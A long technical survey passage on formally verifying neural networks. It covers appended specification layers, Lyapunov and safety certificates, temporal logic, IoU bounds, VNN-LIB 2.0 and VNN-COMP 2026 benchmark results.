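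The flow equations show why the second part needs curved operations. In their standard form, the active power that flows from node i to node j is

pᵢⱼ = Gvᵢ² − vᵢvⱼ(G cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + B sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

where v and θ are the magnitude and phase angle of the voltage at each node, and G and B are constants of the line. The second part of the network also contains sigmoids.

According to Ladner and colleagues, these equations are in the network because the VNN-LIB format had no trigonometric functions. The network outputs the violations, so the query file only has to compare each one with a tolerance. The same two-part network already appeared in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023).

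The 2026 competition had 69 instances of this benchmark:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 60 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 0 |
| NNV | 16 | 3 |
| n2v | 13 | 3 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 3 |

SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds without splitting, proved about a quarter of the instances that α,β-CROWN proved. This fits the earlier result that GenBaB proved more power-flow instances when it split curved operations.

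A proof here means that the violation stays below a tolerance the benchmark's proposers chose. They adjusted this tolerance and the size of the load changes until a simple gradient attack found no counterexample, so the results are more informative about the verifiers than about whether the predictions are safe for a real grid. The proposers acknowledge that the load changes do not exactly match physical laws.

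Training can make such proofs easier. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) add the worst-case violations to the training loss in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. They report what they describe as the first verification of all operational constraints for large power-flow networks, in experiments on grids with 57 to 793 nodes.

### The Lyapunov condition

A controller is a function π that takes the state x of a system, such as the position and speed of a drone, and returns an action u. The system's dynamics f then give the next state, x⁺ = f(x, u). The controller is stable if it brings the system back to a target state, here x = 0, from every nearby starting point.

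Simulating every trajectory is impossible, so engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it has to fall at every step:

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0 in the region.

Checking this condition requires one graph that contains the controller, the dynamics and V:

1. The controller computes u = π(x).
2. The dynamics compute x⁺ = f(x, u).
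3. Two copies of V, with the same weights, compute V(x) and V(x⁺).
4. A final affine layer returns g(x) = V(x) − V(x⁺).

The verifier has to show that g is positive. The input x reaches the last layer both through the controller and directly, so the graph needs a connection that carries x past the controller. The competition benchmark LinearizeNN uses the same kind of connection to check a simpler condition, that a network's output stays close to a linear function of its input. Its proposers added the connection because VNN-LIB could not express a comparison between outputs and inputs.

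The decrease usually holds only near the target, in a set of states with V(x) < c. The next state also has to stay inside the region where the verifier checks V. If r(x⁺) is positive exactly when the next state lies in that region, the full condition is

max(V(x) − c, min(V(x) − V(x⁺), r(x⁺))) > 0,

by the rules for "if" and AND from earlier.

A one-dimensional system shows what makes the decrease hard to bound. Let x⁺ = x + u, with the controller u = −0.1x and V(x) = x². Then x⁺ = 0.9x and g(x) = x² − 0.81x². The table gives lower bounds on g for two ranges of x:

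| Method | x from 0.5 to 1 | x from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals for each square | −0.56 | −0.80 |
| Best lines for each square | 0.036 | −0.117 |
| Squares combined into 0.19x² | 0.0475 | 0.0019 |

Interval bounds fail on both ranges because they don't account for both squares depending on x. Linear bounds work on the narrower range, but the verifier has to split the wider one. Splitting it at 0.22 and 0.47 makes all three bounds positive. Combining the squares by hand gives the exact minimum without any splits, but this works only because the system is so simple.

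With separate lines, the upper end of each part can be at most about 2.5 times its lower end, so the number of parts grows without limit as the range approaches zero. At x = 0, V(x) and V(x⁺) are equal, so g is zero and no verifier can prove that it is positive. A user therefore has to leave out a small neighbourhood of the target or handle it with another argument.

### Two control benchmarks

LSNC-ReLU checks the Lyapunov condition for a drone model with a six-dimensional state. The whole network has 275 parameters. Each instance covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which excludes the target if c₁ is positive. If V falls by at least δ at every state in a ring, the system cannot stay in it for more than (c₂ − c₁)/δ steps. A proof for one ring does not show what happens after the state leaves it.

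The cersyve benchmark concerns safety instead of stability. A safety certificate is a function h that is at least zero on a set of states from which the system should remain safe. Let s(x) be positive when state x satisfies the safety constraint. Two properties then have to hold for every x with h(x) ≥ 0: s(x) is positive, and h(x⁺) is at least zero. By the second property the system never leaves the set, and by the first every state in it is safe, so the system is safe forever. One way to write both as layers is to require

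max(−h(x), s(x)) > 0 and max(−h(x), h(x⁺)) > 0.

The cersyve benchmark uses the entire bounded state space as its input region, while most other benchmarks check small regions around data points. It includes certificates before and after fine-tuning, for control tasks with two to six state dimensions. The 2026 competition used 12 instances from cersyve and 80 from LSNC-ReLU. A dash means that the verifier solved no instance or did not enter.

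| Verifier | cersyve proofs | cersyve counterexamples | LSNC-ReLU proofs | LSNC-ReLU counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | 6 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 6 | – | – |
| PyRAT | 5 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| CORA | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| ACT | 3 | 6 | – | – |
| NNV | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 6 | – | – |

SuperSimple found every counterexample in cersyve but proved no instances, so bounds without splitting seem too loose over regions this wide. On LSNC-ReLU, only two verifiers proved anything. Those two proved or refuted all 80 instances, with less than half a minute available for each on average. The network has only 275 parameters, so its size cannot explain why the others failed. A more likely reason is that V(x) and V(x⁺) are close together and depend on the same six numbers, as in the one-dimensional example.

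### Proofs about approximate systems

LSNC-ReLU replaces the drone's equations of motion, which contain sines and cosines, with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so the whole graph contains no other nonlinear operation. More verifiers can then read the problem, but a proof covers only the imitation, not the original equations. The cersyve networks also contain only affine layers, skip connections and ReLUs, although some of the tasks have nonlinear dynamics. This suggests that cersyve uses approximations too.

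A proof carries over to the real dynamics if the approximation error is small enough. Suppose the real next state differs from the predicted one by at most e, and V differs between any two states by at most L times the distance between them. The real V(x⁺) can then exceed the predicted one by at most Le, so a proven decrease of more than Le ensures that V also decreases under the real dynamics.

Near the target, this margin is too small to cover the error. Suppose the real next state in the one-dimensional system is 0.9x plus an error of up to 0.01. In the worst case, the distance from the target falls only if 0.9|x| + 0.01 < |x|, or |x| > 0.1. The proof then shows that the system gets close to the target, but not that it reaches it.

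The cGAN benchmark depends on a learned component in a different way. Its network generates camera images of a car at a requested distance, but there is no known formula for the distance shown in an image. The proposers therefore append a second trained network that estimates it, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the request. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 instances, eight of them by proof. These proofs show that the two networks agree, but they apply to the distance shown in the images only as far as the second network estimates it correctly.

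### Temporal logic

With a Lyapunov function or safety certificate, verifying a condition on a single step covers all future time. Without one, a user can still unroll the controller and dynamics for a fixed number of steps.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for conditions on such sequences. As *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) explains, "always" means that a condition holds throughout a time interval, and "eventually" means that it holds at some point in the interval. STL also assigns each formula a number, its robustness, which is positive if the sequence satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks* (2022) points out that computing this number can involve nested maxima and minima.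 "Always" is a minimum over time steps and "eventually" is a maximum, so the construction for AND and OR turns any STL formula over linear inequalities and a fixed number of steps into ReLU layers.

For example, let aₜ be a drone's altitude at step t. The requirement "at every step up to 20, the drone is above 2 metres within three further steps" becomes

min over t = 0, …, 20 of max(aₜ − 2, aₜ₊₁ − 2, aₜ₊₂ − 2, aₜ₊₃ − 2).

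Encoding this condition directly takes 83 pairwise maxima and minima, as well as 23 copies of the controller and dynamics. Because the outer operation is an AND, the user can drop it and check 21 ORs separately, each with the adjustable lower line.

Reversing the order makes the condition harder to verify. "At some step from 0 to 10, the drone is above 2 metres and stays there for four more steps" is an OR of eleven ANDs, so the inner minima use the rigid upper line. Expanding it directly into an AND of ORs gives 5¹¹ ORs, about 49 million. But only 85 of them are needed because the eleven runs of steps overlap so much, and a verifier could check those 85 one by one.

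Training a controller on this number raises a different problem, because maxima and minima have corners where the gradient is undefined. *Neural Controller Synthesis* therefore uses a smooth approximation, which approaches the true robustness as a parameter β grows. Verifying the smooth version can be unsound. A common smooth maximum of n numbers dᵢ is (1/β) ln Σ exp(βdᵢ), which can exceed the true maximum by up to ln(n)/β, so it can be positive even when every dᵢ is negative. Verifying the exact formula avoids this error, as does requiring the smooth maximum to exceed ln(n)/β.

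### Relaxations for particular formulas

So far the verifier has bounded each operation in the condition separately. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, relax the condition as a whole. They write a condition as F(x, y) ≤ 0, where y is the network's output, and look for a convex set that contains every point (x, y, z) with z = F(x, y). A solver then maximises z over this set and the triangle relaxations of the ReLUs. If the maximum is negative, the condition holds.

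One of their conditions limits how bad a classifier's mistakes can be. Mistaking a car for a truck matters less than mistaking it for a cat, so each pair of classes has a distance dⱼ, taken from a dictionary of word meanings. The average distance from the right class, weighted by the softmax probabilities, must not exceed a threshold ε. Multiplying by the denominator of softmax turns this into

Σ exp(yⱼ)(dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0,

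which contains no division. Qin and colleagues enclose each exponential between its curve and its chord.

In another condition, from physics, a network predicts the next state of a damped pendulum, and the energy of the predicted state must not exceed that of the current state. The energy is mgz + ½ml²ω², where m is the mass, l the length, g the gravitational acceleration, z the height and ω the angular velocity. The condition has the same form as Lyapunov decrease, except that the network models the dynamics and the energy may stay the same.

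For quadratic conditions like this one, Qin and colleagues introduce a variable for every product of two quantities. If a is at least l_a and b is at least l_b, then (a − l_a)(b − l_b) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

ab ≥ l_b·a + l_a·b − l_a·l_b.

The other combinations of lower and upper limits give three similar inequalities. These constrain each product separately, so Qin and colleagues add a semidefinite constraint that links the products. Suppose a and b range from −1 to 1 and the condition contains a² − 2ab + b². The separate inequalities allow a² = b² = 0 with ab = 1, so they give a lower bound of −2. The expression equals (a − b)², so its true minimum is 0, which the semidefinite constraint recovers.

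Qin and colleagues measured tightness by comparing the share of test inputs they could prove with the share for which an attack found no violation. The true share lies between the two. For the pendulum they compared the proofs with a search over a grid of 239,000 points. The table gives the difference in percentage points:

| Condition | Smaller input change | Larger input change |
|---|---|---|
| Average class distance, CIFAR-10 | under 0.9 | under 0.9 |
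| Error in the sum of 2 digits | 4.2 | 19.9 |
| Error in the sum of 3 digits | 14.1 | 49.7 |
| Error in the sum of 4 digits | 26.1 | 51.8 |
| Minimum entropy, MNIST | 19.9 | about 44 |
| Pendulum energy | 4.0 | 22.1 |

The changes are 2/255 and 6/255 for images, and 0.02 and 0.06 for the pendulum. For two digits, the paper's main text reports smaller gaps than its appendix, which supplies the figures here: under 1.5 points and about 13 points. Either way, the gap depends heavily on the formula. The class distance needs one exponential per class, while the error in a sum multiplies the probabilities for several digits. Qin and colleagues suspect that these products loosen the relaxation.

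They also tested the effect of the semidefinite constraint on a second pendulum network, where it raised the share of proven inputs by 0.9 percentage points for changes up to 0.02 and by up to 4.8 points for larger ones. This network had only 120 parameters, and the size of the relaxation grows quadratically with the number of inputs and outputs. Qin and colleagues conclude that the simplest relaxations are often good enough when the input region is small.

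### Overlap of bounding boxes

The usual measure of how accurately an object detector places its boxes is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area shared by the predicted box and the true box by the total area they cover. If the areas are A and T and the shared area is I,

IoU = I/(A + T − I).

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, try to prove that the intersection over union (IoU) stays above 0.5 when an image changes slightly. They use auto_LiRPA to get an interval for each of the predicted box's four coordinates, then compare two ways of bounding IoU from these intervals.

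The composed method applies interval arithmetic to each minimum, product, sum and division in turn. The purpose-built method treats the formula as a whole and uses the fact that moving one coordinate towards its true value never lowers IoU. The lowest IoU therefore occurs with every coordinate at one end of its interval, so the method needs to check only a few boxes.

For example, let the true box be a square from 0 to 10 in both directions, and let each coordinate of the predicted box be off by up to 1. The worst predicted box runs from 1 to 9 in both directions and has an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only 64/(144 + 100 − 64) ≈ 0.356, because it combines the smallest box's overlap (I = 64) with the largest box's area (A = 144).

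The IoU bound is loose because the areas I and A depend on the same four coordinates, and separate intervals do not capture this dependence. Removing the division does not fix the problem. IoU is at least 0.5 exactly when 1.5I − 0.5A − 0.5T is at least zero, but separate intervals for I and A give this expression a lower bound of only −26.

Cohen and colleagues tested both methods on small networks that locate a handwritten digit or an airport runway. The table shows the percentage of runway images with a proven IoU of at least 0.5. CROWN supplied the coordinate intervals for both methods:

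| Change to the image | Composed | Purpose-built |
|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.0004 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| Noise up to 0.0006 | 2.8 | 75.0 |
| Noise up to 0.0008 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Brightness up to 0.004 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
| Brightness up to 0.008 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| Contrast, setting 0.02 | 32.0 | 58.8 |

The purpose-built bound takes longer to compute, but this time is negligible compared with the time taken to bound the network. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) derives similar worst cases in closed form for boxes that share a corner. If the true box measures x by y and the predicted box is smaller in both directions, x₁ by y₁, then moving the predicted box's free corner by up to ε leaves an IoU of at least (x₁ − ε)(y₁ − ε)/(xy).

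A better bound on the condition cannot make up for loose bounds on the network. With CROWN-IBP instead of CROWN, the purpose-built method proved the condition for only 8.3% of the runway images at the lowest noise level, fewer than the composed method did with CROWN. It proved the condition for none of the images at a noise level of 0.0006.

### Composed or purpose-built bounds

The runway results show that a purpose-built bound can be much tighter than a composed one when the formula uses the same quantities several times, but not that it is better in a verifier that can split. In the example with the square, halving the intervals of all four coordinates gives 16 parts, and interval arithmetic proves 15 of them. Halving the intervals of the remaining part completes the proof. The composed formula reaches the same answer with 33 bound calculations, including the two that failed.

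Both of Cohen and colleagues' methods also start from a separate interval for each box coordinate. If noise moves the whole box sideways, its left and right edges move together, but the intervals allow one to move without the other. Appending the IoU formula to the network and using linear bounds throughout would preserve some of this dependence between coordinates. A purpose-built bound could do the same if it were a linear function of the coordinates, because the verifier could then propagate it back through the network to the image.

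α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 power-flow instances by composing general methods for sines and products and using splitting. Designing a new relaxation for each physical constraint would have taken much more human effort. For most conditions, it therefore makes sense to first try appending the formula to the network as layers, after cancelling shared terms and removing divisions by hand. A purpose-built bound is worth the effort for a formula such as IoU, which many users need in the same form and whose worst case is easy to derive.

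## Does a richer specification language replace appended layers?

Some conditions involve a network's inputs or a second run of the network, so they can't be written as a function of a single run's outputs. Users can still check such conditions by rewiring the network before they append the final layers. With VNN-LIB 2.0, they can instead state the condition in the query file and leave the network unchanged. The small numerical examples below do not come from published papers.

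### Carrying the input to the output

To relate outputs to inputs, a user can add a skip connection, which carries the input x around the network unchanged. The graph then joins x with the network's output y = f(x) into one list, (y, x), which the appended layers take as input.

LinearizeNN, one of the benchmarks in Ladner and colleagues' competition report, works this way. Its network controls an aircraft on a taxiway. The four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two variables that change the surroundings. The first part of the network generates a camera image from these inputs, and the second part, the controller, reads the image.

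The benchmark's proposers had approximated the controller by a set of linear models, each valid in one region of inputs, and wanted to limit the error. For one such model the condition is

Ax + b + e₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the lowest and highest errors allowed. With a single output, A is one row a, and the condition takes two rows over the list (y, x): (1, −a) with offset b + e₁, and (−1, a) with offset −b − e₂.

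Comparing the output with the input adds nothing that a linear verifier has to relax. CROWN's backward pass ends in a linear function of x, so the terms from the skip connection are added to its coefficients. Suppose f(x) = ReLU(x + 1), x ranges from 0 to 1, and the user wants to bound f(x) − x. The ReLU is stable, so the backward pass gives x + 1 − x = 1, which is exact. Bounding f(x) and x separately only shows that the difference lies between 0 and 2.

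Nine verifiers solved all 60 LinearizeNN instances in 2026, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for the other. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved only 14. The comparison itself needs no relaxation, so SuperSimple probably lost precision inside the network.

### Joining two runs

A network is monotonic if its output never falls when a chosen input rises. Checking this around a fixed point x₀ involves only one run of the network, because f(x₀) is a known number that the condition can use as an offset. For arbitrary pairs of inputs, the verifier has to handle two runs of the network at once.

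The usual construction joins two copies of the network into one graph. Its inputs are x and an increase δ ≥ 0. An affine layer turns them into x and x + δ, and each of these goes through its own copy of the network. In every layer, the joint weight matrix contains the original matrix W twice on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the copies don't interact. A final affine layer subtracts the outputs:

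g(x, δ) = f(x + δ) − f(x).

Using δ as an input keeps the input region a box. If the user supplied the two points directly, the region would need the constraint that one is at least as large as the other, and many verifiers accept only boxes. At δ = 0 the function g is zero, so the condition needs a small tolerance, such as g > −0.001.

Equivalence of two networks f and h needs a simpler graph, because both receive the same x. The condition that each output differs by less than ε takes two rows per output:

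fᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x) + ε > 0 and hᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x) + ε > 0.

This makes ten rows joined by AND for the five outputs of ACAS Xu, so the user doesn't have to append any ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues' confidence conditions also use two copies of a network.

Joined copies can be hard to bound even when the network is trivial. Let f(x) = ReLU(x), with x from −1 to 1 and δ from 0 to 1. The function never decreases, so the true minimum of g is 0. Linear bounds use the lower line λ(x + δ) for the first ReLU and the upper line (x + 1)/2 for the second, which gives

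g ≥ (λ − ½)x + λδ − ½.

The best slope is λ = ½, which gives a bound of −0.5. The two lines are valid separately, but they don't reflect that both ReLUs have almost the same input.

Splitting the second ReLU solves this example. When x ≤ 0, that ReLU outputs zero and g is at least 0. When x ≥ 0, both ReLUs pass their inputs through and g equals δ. But a joined graph has twice as many ReLUs as a single copy, so if one copy has 20 unstable ReLUs, the worst-case number of cases rises from about a million to about a trillion.

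A verifier can avoid the split by using the relation between the copies. Because x + δ is at least x, the difference ReLU(x + δ) − ReLU(x) always lies between 0 and δ. To apply such a rule at every layer, the verifier must match each neuron in one copy to its counterpart in the other, but a merged file doesn't record these pairs.

### Two objections to merging

Roy and colleagues object to merging networks because solvers can't then share bounds across copies of the same network, and because the file they verify is not the one that runs in the deployed system.

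The computation saved by sharing bounds depends on the condition. If both copies take inputs from the same region, their hidden neurons have identical intervals, and a solver could compute these once. Full CROWN does most of its work on hidden neurons, so this could save close to half the computation. In the monotonicity example, though, the second copy's inputs range from −1 to 2, so intervals that serve both copies would be looser than necessary for the first. Roy and colleagues say sharing improves efficiency drastically, but they report no measurements.

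The objection about files is weaker when the user only adds layers after the output. The verified network then begins with the deployed network, unchanged, and a script can check this by removing the extra layers. Merging a specification matrix into the last layer makes the check harder and changes the rounding, because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. A file that joins copies of the network differs from the deployed file throughout.

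Even without an appended layer, the verified file may differ from the deployed one. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that developers usually convert a trained network to ONNX for the verifier and then assume that the result holds for the original. No tool translates the ONNX file back. The objection therefore applies fully only where the deployed system runs the ONNX file.

### What version 2.0 adds

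A VNN-LIB 2.0 query declares one or more networks with named inputs and outputs, then lists assertions about them. To check monotonicity, the user declares the network twice and marks the second declaration `equal-to` the first. The assertions describe a counterexample, in which the second input is at least as large as the first but its output is lower.

The keyword `equal-to` means that both declarations refer to the same model file, so two separate files don't qualify even if they compute the same function. The keyword `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same structure and different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Both keywords identify which neurons correspond, so the solver can transfer bounds or track differences.

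A query can also name a hidden layer and constrain its values. With appended layers, a user would get the same effect by adding a skip connection from the hidden layer to the output. Ordinary declarations don't depend on the names inside the ONNX file, so a query that uses only these keeps working when someone exports the model again. A hidden-layer declaration refers to a value in the file by its name, so a new export can break the query.

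Every declaration also has a number type, such as 32-bit floating point. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found floating-point counterexamples to proofs based on real numbers. In version 2.0, a user can declare all values as `real`, which explicitly permits the solver to ignore rounding.

The type rules make some comparisons awkward. Two isomorphic networks may use different number types, for example when one is an 8-bit integer version of the other. But both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and the standard doesn't allow conversions, so a user can't directly compare an integer output with a floating-point one without declaring everything as `real`.

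The 2026 competition shows why the meaning of numbers needs to be explicit. On a cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN returned 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each found 17 counterexamples. At least one instance must therefore have both a proof and an accepted counterexample, yet none of the three tools received a penalty, probably because the competition tolerates borderline counterexamples.

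Version 2.0 also has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each query means. Roy and colleagues wrote it in Agda, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Because ONNX itself has no formal semantics, they listed what any model format must supply, including the function that each model computes, and defined VNN-LIB in terms of that list. A complete definition for ONNX models still requires someone to supply the listed items for ONNX. A working group has been developing a semantics for a subset of ONNX since 2024 but has announced no release date.

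### What version 2.0 leaves out

The assertions can use AND, OR, comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Multiplication allows quadratic conditions, such as the pendulum's energy limit when height is an input. The grammar has no division, sine, exponential or softmax. A user can remove division by a positive number by multiplying both sides of the comparison by that number, but the equations in the power-flow benchmark ml4acopf would still have to be part of a network.

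The language also lacks a maximum, although OR can replace it in a comparison. Some conditions are long because the language has no way to name an intermediate result. For instance, the direct formula for "class t stays in the top five" has to list every set of five rivals. An appended sorting layer avoids this list.

Because the language can declare several networks, a user might get around these limits by writing a small second model that computes softmax, declaring it next to the classifier, and asserting that its inputs equal the classifier's logits. The deployed file would stay unchanged, and the condition on probabilities would be an ordinary comparison. But to bound the probabilities precisely, the solver would have to connect the two models, which means appending the layers itself.

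The assertions have no quantifiers, so, like appended layers, they cannot express a condition with "there is" inside "for every" over a continuous range.

It is less clear how much version 1.0 could express. Ladner and colleagues write that it did not support properties with linear arithmetic, but Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and solvers implemented incompatible variants of it, so what users could write probably depended on the solver.

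### What solvers did with it in 2026

Every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both formats. Ladner and colleagues report that tools could read most of the new files and fell back to version 1.0 when they met an unknown construct. Since anything with a version 1.0 equivalent can be expressed with a single network, broad adoption doesn't show that solvers used the new features.

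Four benchmarks in the extended track, with 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances, existed only in version 2.0. Two of them used ACAS Xu networks. Their names indicate that isomorphic_acasxu compares networks with the same structure and monotonic_acasxu checks monotonicity, but the competition report doesn't describe their conditions. Each had 50 instances, and a dash means that the verifier has no result:

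| Verifier | Isomorphic: proofs | Isomorphic: counterexamples | Monotonic: proofs | Monotonic: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 0 | 50 |

Every instance of monotonic_acasxu has a counterexample, so the benchmark tests only how well solvers search for one. A solver can confirm a violation by running the network on two inputs and comparing the results. Proving that two networks agree is harder, and the number of proofs on isomorphic_acasxu ranged from 28 to 46.

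PyRAT's developers attribute its support for these queries to relational zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared symbols, each between −1 and 1. If two networks have the same input, their neurons depend on the same symbols, and subtracting one neuron from the other cancels the common part. For example, suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the two neurons are 2x + 1 and 2.1x + 1. If each is bounded by its own interval, the computed difference can be as large as 4.1. If x is a shared symbol, the difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in size.

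CROWN gets the same result on a joined graph of these two functions, so this cancellation doesn't require a new query language. The language helps by giving the solver the neuron-by-neuron correspondence between the networks.

Agate, in contrast, merges the query and the network into a single model. The competition report doesn't explain how α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, CORA or NNV process queries with several networks. α,β-CROWN supports general computation graphs, so it could join the networks internally, but its results don't indicate whether it does. The ranking on isomorphic_acasxu therefore doesn't show whether solvers do better when they keep the networks separate.

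The new standard also lets a solver reject such queries by reporting that it accepts only one network, and someone then has to merge the files.

### From the requirement to the query

Appended layers can make the original requirement hard to recognise. The drone's steering rule, for instance, uses a probability of 0.1 and an angle of 5 degrees. The ReLU version of the rule contains the constants 25.1, 40 and 15, which come from bounds on the outputs. An engineer who reads only the final network cannot easily tell which rule it encodes, or whether it does so correctly.

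A query file is easier to read, but it can still differ greatly from the requirement, because engineers state requirements about speeds and distances, while networks receive scaled numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the embedding gap. Suppose a rule covers speeds up to 30 metres per second and the network's input is the speed divided by 50. The query should then cover inputs up to 0.6. If developers retrain the network with speeds divided by 40 but keep the old query, the proof covers speeds only up to 24 metres per second.

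Categorical inputs cause a different problem. If a network encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, an exact query needs an OR of two cases for that input, and many such inputs make verification slow. The common shortcut is to allow every value from 0 to 1. A proof is still valid, but the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97, which is not a real input.

Cordeiro and colleagues divide a proof about a complete system into three claims:

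- The network f has a property stated in terms of its scaled inputs and outputs.
- Any network with that property meets the requirement in physical units, once the program scales its inputs and interprets its outputs.
- Any component that meets this requirement makes the whole program behave correctly.

A verifier proves only the claim about f. Appended layers and VNN-LIB 2.0 both help with that proof. The other two claims need a language that can also describe the scaling and the surrounding program.

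Vehicle is a richer specification language. The user writes the requirement in physical units, along with functions that translate to and from the numbers the network uses, and a compiler generates the low-level queries. The type checker compares the sizes of images and output lists before verification starts, which catches a common error. Vehicle can also export the requirement to Agda, where the user can prove claims about the rest of the program, and it can produce a loss function for training from the same source.

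CAISAR, the other high-level language that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, works with many more solvers than Vehicle does. Both languages can refer to a whole dataset, so a user can state robustness once instead of writing a separate file for each image. A file for one small image can be a couple of thousand lines long.

These languages reduce manual work, but the user must trust the compiler. Nobody could prove that a compiler to VNN-LIB 1.0 was correct, because queries in that version had no defined meaning. Version 2.0 removes this obstacle by giving queries a semantics. Roy and colleagues present this semantics as a basis for proofs about compilers and solvers, rather than as a proof itself.

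Shriver and colleagues proved that their reduction for appended layers preserves the answer, but a program that implements it can still contain bugs. A counterexample to the modified graph is also useful only if the tool can recover the original inputs from it, which Agate's competition entry failed to do.

### Networks inside a specification

Some requirements have no formula. A self-driving car should slow down when a stop sign appears, but nobody can define a stop sign as a set of inequalities over pixels. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) use a second network that detects stop signs in place of a definition. The requirement is then that the driving network must choose "decelerate" whenever the detector outputs "yes".

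They introduce a language called NESAL for such conditions. It has a precondition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a postcondition on the results. Appended layers can express the same requirement. Both networks receive the same image, and the condition "if A then B" becomes one maximum for each of the other driving commands j:

max(d_no − d_yes, y_decelerate − yⱼ) > 0,

where d_no and d_yes are the detector's scores. With the commands left, right and accelerate, this makes three ORs that a verifier can check separately.

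Another use is to limit a condition to realistic inputs. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually reproduces images unlike its training data poorly. A user can therefore require the condition to hold only where the autoencoder's error is small. Counterexamples then look more like real images, to the extent that a small error indicates a realistic image.

Xie and colleagues translate each network into constraints on its neurons, then combine all the constraints with the negated condition in one formula. The condition holds if no values satisfy the formula. In their theorem, they mistakenly write "satisfiable" where the surrounding text requires "unsatisfiable". The error does no harm in the paper, but a translator that made it would reverse every answer.

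They built the method into Marabou, a verifier that previously accepted one network per query. They extended the input language, added records of which variable belongs to which network, and adapted how Marabou outputs counterexamples. The core of the solver needed no substantial changes, because after translation it works on a single set of constraints, regardless of how many networks they came from.

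The experiments consisted of 2,200 tasks with small networks that classify digits and traffic signs. The tool proved that whenever a detector reported a given sign, the traffic sign classifier agreed. It found counterexamples to all the other traffic sign conditions and, apart from one timeout, to every digit condition. The proofs are hard to interpret because the precondition allows every possible input, not only photographs. Separately trained networks would rarely agree on all possible inputs, and the condition also holds if a detector never reports its sign.

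### Where appended layers keep an advantage

More tools can read a modified network than a query with several networks. Eleven of the thirteen entrants in VNN-COMP 2026 solved at least one LinearizeNN instance, compared with five for monotonic_acasxu and four for isomorphic_acasxu. Some teams entered only the regular track, so the difference in capability is smaller than the difference in these counts.

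The NN4Sys benchmark shows that users could check monotonicity before version 2.0 existed. Some of its conditions require a larger output for a larger input, yet the benchmark also comes in version 1.0 format, which allows only one network. Its proposers presumably put both runs of the network into one file. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 instances, some of which test other conditions.

Appended layers also let gradient-based attacks search for violations. These attacks need a number that falls as the input gets closer to a violation, and a formula made of AND and OR doesn't provide one. For monotonicity, that number can be f(x + δ) − f(x), which an attack minimises over x and δ. DNNF uses existing attacks in the same way for conditions on one network.
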